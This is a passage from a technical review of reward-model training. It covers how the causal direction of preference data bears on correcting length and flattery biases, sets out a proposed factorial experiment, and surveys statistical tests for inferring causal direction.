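Lu and colleagues impose no independence condition at all. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to predict a representation of the prompt from a response. The prediction error, s, is small when the response clearly reflects the prompt's intent. They add this error to the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair:

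loss = −log σ[(r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r)],

where c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses and k is a constant. They show that the reward learned this way equals the ordinary reward minus k × s, so it favours responses that stay close to the prompt.

If s were unrelated to length, this subtraction could not remove a length bonus from the ordinary reward. The paper's evidence on whether they are related is mixed. Across generated responses, the correlation between s and length was almost zero. But when GPT-4o-mini rewrote responses to make them longer or more flattering, the decoder's error was lower for the original in 87.7% of cases. Rewriting evidently changed s, which could explain why CARP was less sensitive to length in a later test that compared lengthened and shortened versions of the same response. CARP scored 48.0%, close to indifference, while an ordinary reward model scored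 24.6%.

CARP raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%, but its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. Lu and colleagues explain that a refusal can look unrelated to a harmful prompt, so rewarding relevance may conflict with safety. When they used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses, the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

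These five methods can improve reward models, but none of their evaluations compares the marginal and label-conditional penalties on the same data, so the evaluations cannot show whether the causal direction determines which penalty works better.

### A factorial test of causal direction

Answering that question would require changing the direction while keeping the task, the answers and the training procedure as similar as possible. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, could also separate the direction of the data from the origin of the spurious attribute. It would have three factors:

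- Direction: a rater labels finished answers, or the experimenter sets the label and then has answers written to fit it.
- Origin of the attribute: a hidden variable influences both the attribute and the label, or the experimenter adds the attribute after fixing the label.
- Penalty: none, marginal or label-conditional.

This makes 12 combinations. An opening compliment would be a better attribute than length because it is easy to delete from a test answer.

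Each pair could contain one correct answer and one wrong answer, with a compliment in exactly one of them. For causal-direction data with a hidden variable, a coin toss would decide which answer gets the compliment. A simulated rater would choose the correct answer in 40% of pairs and the answer picked by the coin in the other 60%. The chosen answer would be correct in 70% of pairs and contain the compliment in 80%.

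The other three datasets can have the same two rates. When the attribute comes after the label, the experimenter adds a compliment to the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. In the anticausal dataset with a hidden variable, the label agrees with the coin in 80% of pairs. In both anticausal datasets, the experimenter requests a correct chosen answer and a wrong rejected answer in 70% of pairs, and the reverse in the rest.

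The table shows the proportion of correct answers in each dataset, which is also the average of an invariant reward that depends only on correctness.

| Direction and origin of compliment | All answers, with / without | Chosen answers, with / without | Condition the invariant reward meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, hidden variable | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 1.00 | Marginal |
| Causal, added after label | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.70 / 0.70 | Label-conditional |
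| Anticausal, hidden variable | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.70 / 0.70 | Label-conditional |
| Anticausal, added after label | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.70 / 0.70 | Label-conditional |

The theory therefore predicts that the marginal penalty will work better in the first dataset and the conditional penalty in the other three. Comparing the first dataset with the third isolates the effect of direction, and comparing it with the second isolates the effect of the attribute's origin. If the conditional penalty worked better in all four datasets, its success in Wang and colleagues' sycophancy experiment might have nothing to do with the causal graph. If the marginal penalty worked better in both causal-direction datasets, direction would seem to matter more than the theory implies.

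The main measurement should be the change in reward when the experimenter deletes the compliment, divided by the standard deviation of the model's rewards. Without this division, a penalty could appear to work by shrinking every score. The experiment should also measure accuracy on pairs without compliments, since a model can become insensitive to compliments by ignoring quality as well. The same value of λ can affect the model more under one penalty than the other, so the experiment should try a range of values for each and compare the models' sensitivity to compliments at the same accuracy.

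All four datasets should use the same prompts, writing models and number of pairs, with several training runs for each combination. Placing the compliments independently of the prompt would keep difficult questions from creating another link between compliments and correctness. A second stage could apply PPO and count compliments per answer, to see whether small differences between reward models grow during reinforcement learning. Human raters could then replace the simulated rater in the first dataset, to test whether the prediction holds when the experimenter does not control how strongly compliments influence the label.

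## Inferring the direction from the data

If a preference dataset has no record of how its developers made it, or combines data from several procedures, an analyst may try to infer the causal direction from the texts and labels. Researchers have proposed several methods for other kinds of data, including translations, product reviews and images, but each needs an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

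### The principle of independent mechanisms

The most common assumption is the principle of independent mechanisms, a general form of the idea that Schölkopf and colleagues applied to digit recognition. It holds that the distribution of the cause, P(C), and the mechanism that produces the effect, P(E | C), share no information, so either could change without the other. Jin and colleagues give the example of one person writing questions and another answering them. The answers depend heavily on the questions, but replacing either person would not change how the other behaves. The principle would fail in a classroom where the questioner knows the respondent and adjusts the questions to suit them.

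In the reverse direction, P(E) and P(C | E) usually share information. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses this asymmetry to infer the causal direction even when there is no noise and each variable determines the other. Suppose the cause x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the effect is y = x². Half of the effects lie below 0.25, because the curve is flat near zero. An analyst who mistook y for the cause would find its values concentrated where the supposed mechanism, √y, is steepest. That would be a strange coincidence if the distribution and the mechanism had separate origins.

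Their method does not carry over directly to preferences, since nobody can reconstruct two texts from a one-bit label. The principle behind it is also doubtful for preferences, because developers often generate responses with models that have already had preference training. Such a model tends to write what raters like, so the distribution of the texts carries information about the raters even when the texts came first.

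### Comparing description lengths

Jin and colleagues turn the principle into a test based on compression. If the cause and the mechanism share no information, describing the cause first and then the effect given the cause should take no more space than the reverse:

K(P_C) + K(P_{E|C}) ≤ K(P_E) + K(P_{C|E}),

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces a distribution. No algorithm can compute K in general, so they estimate how many bits a neural network needs to encode the data. They split each dataset into ten parts of increasing size. The first part costs as much as if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. A model trained on the earlier parts then encodes each new part, and a sentence costs −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it.

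With perfect models, both orders would give the same total, because they describe the same pairs. Any difference comes from how much data the models need to predict well, and the test assumes the causal order is easier to learn.

Jin and colleagues tried this on translations, where the original text is the cause and the translation is the effect. They identified the originals by the speakers' native languages in European Parliament debates and by translation records on a news site. The table shows the total code length in thousands of bits.

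| Original and translation | Original first | Translation first |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish to English | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English to French | 524 | 590 |
| French to English | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish to French | 759 | 811 |
| French to Spanish | 721 | 761 |

Starting with the original gave the shorter code in five of the six datasets. Random guessing would do at least this well 11% of the time. For English and French, starting with English gave the shorter code whichever language was the original. Jin and colleagues suggest that this may be because the dataset was too small or because shared grammar and meaning confounded the two texts. They know of no established way to test whether such differences in code length are statistically significant.

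Preference pairs would be much harder to test. Jin and colleagues chose translation partly because its two sides are similar in size and form, whereas a preference label is one bit about two texts. If the two responses take 1,200 bits to encode, knowing the label saves at most one bit on average. Small differences in how well the language models train could easily outweigh that saving. The analyst would also have to randomize the order of the responses first. Jin and colleagues did not try the test on preference data.

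### Signs of direction in training results

The principle also implies that semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to the labelled examples, should help in the anticausal direction but not in the causal one. The extra inputs give more information about P(X), which should help to predict the label only if P(X) carries information about P(Y | X). Domain adaptation, which transfers a model to a new source of data, should show the opposite pattern, because a causal mechanism can stay the same when the inputs change.

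Jin and colleagues first checked the prediction about semi-supervised learning on artificial data. They encrypted English sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, then added noise to whichever version they had chosen as the effect. Extra unlabelled text improved recovery of the cause by 38 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, but improved prediction of the effect by only 2 to 4 points. The additional training task, repairing corrupted text, closely resembles recovering a clean cause from a noisy effect, which may explain part of the difference.

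They then surveyed published results on language tasks:

| Method | Average gain, causal tasks | Average gain, anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | 0.04 (55 results) | 1.70 (50 results) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 (22 results) | 1.26 (11 results) | 0.023 |

Both differences match the prediction, though Jin and colleagues caution that selection bias and unequal research effort across tasks may have amplified them. They suggest that an analyst could also use such gains to infer an unknown direction. This would be unreliable for a single dataset because the gains vary widely. The gains from semi-supervised learning had standard deviations of 4.23 on causal tasks and 2.05 on anticausal ones. If the gains are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen anticausal result exceeds a randomly chosen causal one only about 64% of the time.

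An analyst could run this test on preferences by training one reward model on labelled pairs alone and another with unlabelled pairs added. But most reward models start from a language model that has already learned the distribution of text, so more unlabelled pairs may add little whether the data are causal or anticausal.

### Reading the direction from a single review

The methods so far give one answer for a whole dataset. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, instead classify each review separately, according to whether the text led to the star rating or the rating led to the text. A sentiment model scores every sentence from 1 to 5, giving s₁, …, s_n. They then compare the actual rating with two predictions:

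average = (s₁ + … + s_n) / n
peak–end = (most intense score + s_n) / 2,

where the most intense score is the one furthest from the neutral value of 3. If the rating is closer to the average, they conclude that the text came first. If it is closer to the peak–end value, they conclude that the rating came first.

The second prediction comes from a 1993 psychology study by Kahneman and colleagues, which found that people's memories of an experience depend disproportionately on its most intense moment and its end. Lyu and colleagues associate this pattern with fast, intuitive judgment, in which a reviewer forms an opinion and then writes to justify it. They associate averaging with slow, deliberate judgment, in which the reviewer lists good and bad points before choosing a rating.

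By this rule, the text came first in 56% of 34,851 Yelp reviews, 54% of 2,582 Amazon reviews and 39% of 9,696 app reviews. Lyu and colleagues had no record of how the reviewers worked, so the accuracy of these classifications is unknown. A rule unrelated to direction could also produce a roughly even split. Veitch and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both treat review sentiment as anticausal throughout.

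One of the paper's examples shows how fragile the rule can be. A four-star restaurant review has sentence scores of 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. The average, 3.9, is closer to the four-star rating than the peak–end value, 3.1, so the review counts as text first. But the final sentence, scored as strongly negative, is a tip to ask for two dipping sauces because one isn't enough. If the model had scored it as neutral, the average would have been 4.19 and the peak–end value 3.84, and the rule would have produced the opposite classification.

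Lyu and colleagues offer indirect support from prompting. They asked language models to predict the ratings of Yelp reviews, using prompts that described either the text or the rating as coming first. The prompt that matched a review's classification did better than the mismatched one for five of six models on rating-first reviews, but for only three on text-first reviews. On rating-first reviews, the rating-first prompt raised GPT-4's F1 score from 62.6 to 76.8, but the text-first prompt also raised it, to 72.5, so much of the improvement didn't depend on matching the prompt to the supposed direction.

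The psychological assumption depends on two further inferences, and either could be wrong. The 1993 study concerned moments of an experience, but the test uses sentences in a later description, and the last sentence may not describe the end of the experience. Fast judgment also does not necessarily mean that the rating came first. Someone could write a careful list of points and then rate the product on the strongest one.

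Lyu and colleagues tested only reviews. To run the same test on preference pairs, an analyst would need a quality score for every sentence in both responses, and would then check whether averages or peak–end values better predicted which response won. The two rules would often predict the same winner, and in those cases a one-bit label cannot show which rule was closer to the rater's judgment. Even a clear result would show how the rater judged the texts, not whether the texts or the judgment came first, because a hurried rater who notices only the worst mistake and the last sentence is still responding to finished answers.

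### Adding noise to the labels

In *A Robust Method to Discover Causal or Anticausal Relation*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a test, based on independent mechanisms, that tolerates labelling errors. They first group the inputs into as many clusters as there are classes, without using the labels. They then match each cluster to a class so that the clusters disagree with the recorded labels as little as possible. Finally, they flip more and more of the labels at random and measure how the disagreement changes.

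In causal-direction data, P(X) should reveal nothing about the label, so the clusters should be no better than random guesses. Flipping labels then makes no difference. In anticausal data, the clusters should partly recover the classes, and flipping labels should spoil the match. With two classes, if a proportion R of the labels disagree with the clusters and the analyst flips a proportion ρ independently of this disagreement, the new disagreement is

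R + (1 − 2R)ρ.

Any amount of noise leaves R unchanged if it is 0.5, but flipping 30% of the labels raises an R of 0.1 to 0.34. Yao and colleagues vary the flipping rate across inputs so that regions with opposite patterns do not cancel out. They fit a line to the disagreement at 20 noise levels, repeat the procedure 30 times, and classify the data as anticausal if the average slope differs significantly from zero.

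The method assumes that the inputs and labels have no hidden common cause. Existing labelling errors must be spread evenly across the wrong classes, which is always true when there are only two classes. The clustering must also be able to find the classes, for instance because few inputs lie near the boundaries between them. If the clustering fails, even anticausal data can produce a flat line, and the test would classify the data as causal.

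Yao and colleagues averaged accuracy over ten versions of each dataset, most with added label errors. The test was right 96.2% of the time on 13 anticausal datasets. On six causal datasets, it was right only 51.6% of the time, compared with 40% for the best competing method. Without the synthetic dataset, the test's average on causal data falls to 42%. If the two directions were equally common, accuracies of 96.2% and 51.6% would make an "anticausal" result correct about two times in three and a "causal" result correct about 93% of the time.

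One medical dataset, with 120 cases, came out as anticausal in all 30 repetitions. Yao and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause. The small sample could also be responsible, because matching clusters to classes after seeing the labels produces some agreement by chance. The repetitions vary the added noise but reuse the same cases, so they cannot show whether the agreement was accidental.

A strong length bias in human preferences could also mislead the test. Suppose the clusters separate pairs where the first response is longer from pairs where the second is longer, and raters choose the longer response 80% of the time. The disagreement rises from 0.2 to 0.38 when the analyst flips 30% of the labels. The test would classify the data as anticausal, although the raters were judging finished answers. This would lead the analyst to choose the wrong penalty for correcting the length bias.

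The direction is even harder to infer from relabelled data. Yao and colleagues tested five versions of an image collection. Its creators had gathered the pictures by category, and other people later labelled them by looking at them. All five results were anticausal. This is reasonable if the target is the original category, but the recorded labels were effects of the images. Geng and colleagues' preference pairs have the same structure. If clustering perfectly identified which model wrote each response, the slope would be 1 with the model-size labels and 0.61 with GPT-4o's labels, which agreed with the model-size labels 80.5% of the time. Both versions would count as anticausal, even though GPT-4o labelled finished responses.

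Yao and colleagues used images and numerical or categorical tables, but no preference pairs. To adapt the test, an analyst would have to randomize the order of the two responses in each pair, then cluster the pairs instead of single responses. Ordinary clustering would probably sort pairs by topic, which doesn't indicate which response is better. Clustering the difference between the two responses' internal representations might work better, because taking the difference would remove much of the topic.

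### Choosing an invariance during training

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to find the direction and train an invariant model at the same time. Their data come from several environments, such as hospitals, and a variable E records the environment of each example. The model converts an input X into a representation φ(X), and each candidate structure implies a different condition:

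- φ(X) ⊥ E | L if the label causes the features.
- L ⊥ E | φ(X) if the features cause the label and a hidden confounder acts through the features.
- φ(X) ⊥ E if the features cause the label and a hidden confounder affects both the label and other features.

They reason that a model can satisfy the correct condition and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one means discarding useful information. During training they measure the violation V_k of each condition with HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, and give it the weight

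w_k = exp(−βV_k) / Σ_j exp(−βV_j).

Suppose the three violations are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. With β = 1, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. With β = 50, they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.01. Behnam and Wang increase β gradually, so that the weight does not concentrate on one condition while the model's early estimates are unreliable. After training, they select the structure with the smallest violation.

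The distributions of inputs, of inputs given the label, and of labels given the input must all vary enough across environments to make each condition testable. The environments should act through hidden confounders without directly changing the relationship between features and label, and the data must be faithful to the graph. In one simulation, the method found the correct structure in 71.5% of runs with two environments, 89.0% with three and 96.5% with four. Behnam and Wang recommend using at least three environments.

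With three environments and 5,000 simulated examples, accuracy was at least 95% for every structure. On five datasets simulated from published causal networks, it ranged from 75% to 95%, but none of these networks had the anticausal structure.

The results on images are less convincing. On digits whose colour was misleading in the test data, the method selected the anticausal structure in 92% of runs and reached 45.2% accuracy, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training. There were two classes, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Behnam and Wang also tuned the penalty strength on the test environment. Kaur and colleagues' method, which takes the type of relationship and each image's colour as inputs, reached 70.4% on a similar task.

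Behnam and Wang used photographs and drawings of seven kinds of object, in four visual styles. The selected structure switched between causal and anticausal depending on which three styles they used for training. A significance test rejected all the candidate conditions each time, so they describe the selected structure as only the closest match. An analyst can use such a rejection as a warning not to trust the result.

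Their conditions resemble the marginal and label-conditional ones, but they use E, which records where an example came from, instead of the spurious attribute Z, which is a property of the text. A dataset could contain both long and short answers from every source, in which case making φ(X) independent of the source would not make it independent of length.

Behnam and Wang suggest that a sensitive attribute such as race could replace E if it enters the causal graph in the same way. Length and compliments don't enter it that way, because the text determines them. If an ordinary model learns the exact probability of the label given the text, Z adds nothing to that prediction, so L ⊥ Z | f(X) holds automatically. The method could therefore select the second condition, which would not prevent the model from rewarding length.

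To use the method on preferences, an analyst would need a representation of each pair and at least three sources of pairs, such as different rater groups or periods. Behnam and Wang propose treating users, cultural groups or time windows as environments in studies of conversations with AI, but their experiments do not include preference pairs. All the sources would also have to share the same causal direction. An extension lets the structure vary between features but not between records, so it doesn't handle a file that mixes judged and constructed pairs.

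### Testing compared with keeping a record

Jin and colleagues recommend recording the direction when collecting data, either for the whole dataset or for each example. For preference data, this takes one extra field per pair. The tests would be unlikely to match the reliability of this record, even if they worked as well on preferences as on their original data. Most also give a single answer for each dataset. The Tülu 3 mix is about 93% judged pairs, so a test that correctly identified the majority direction would still be wrong for the rest.

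Unlike a test of direction, a record can also contain the other facts that the choice of condition depends on, such as which responses the developer discarded and which model wrote each one.

When records are wrong or incomplete, the texts may offer clues. In the earlier examples, both responses are correct in 25% of the causal pairs but only 9% of the anticausal ones, because the anticausal procedure requires one good answer and one bad one. But discarding ties lowers the causal figure to 20%, and relabelling the anticausal pairs would leave their figure at 9%. These percentages reflect how the pairs were assembled, which does not always indicate where the labels came from.

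Before relying on any of these tests, researchers could try them on preference data with a known history. HH-RLHF would provide causal-direction pairs and RLCD anticausal ones, with response order randomized in both. Geng and colleagues' pairs would be the most demanding case, because the same texts have two sets of labels. A test that gave the same answer for both sets would be detecting how the texts arose, and could not show where the labels came from.
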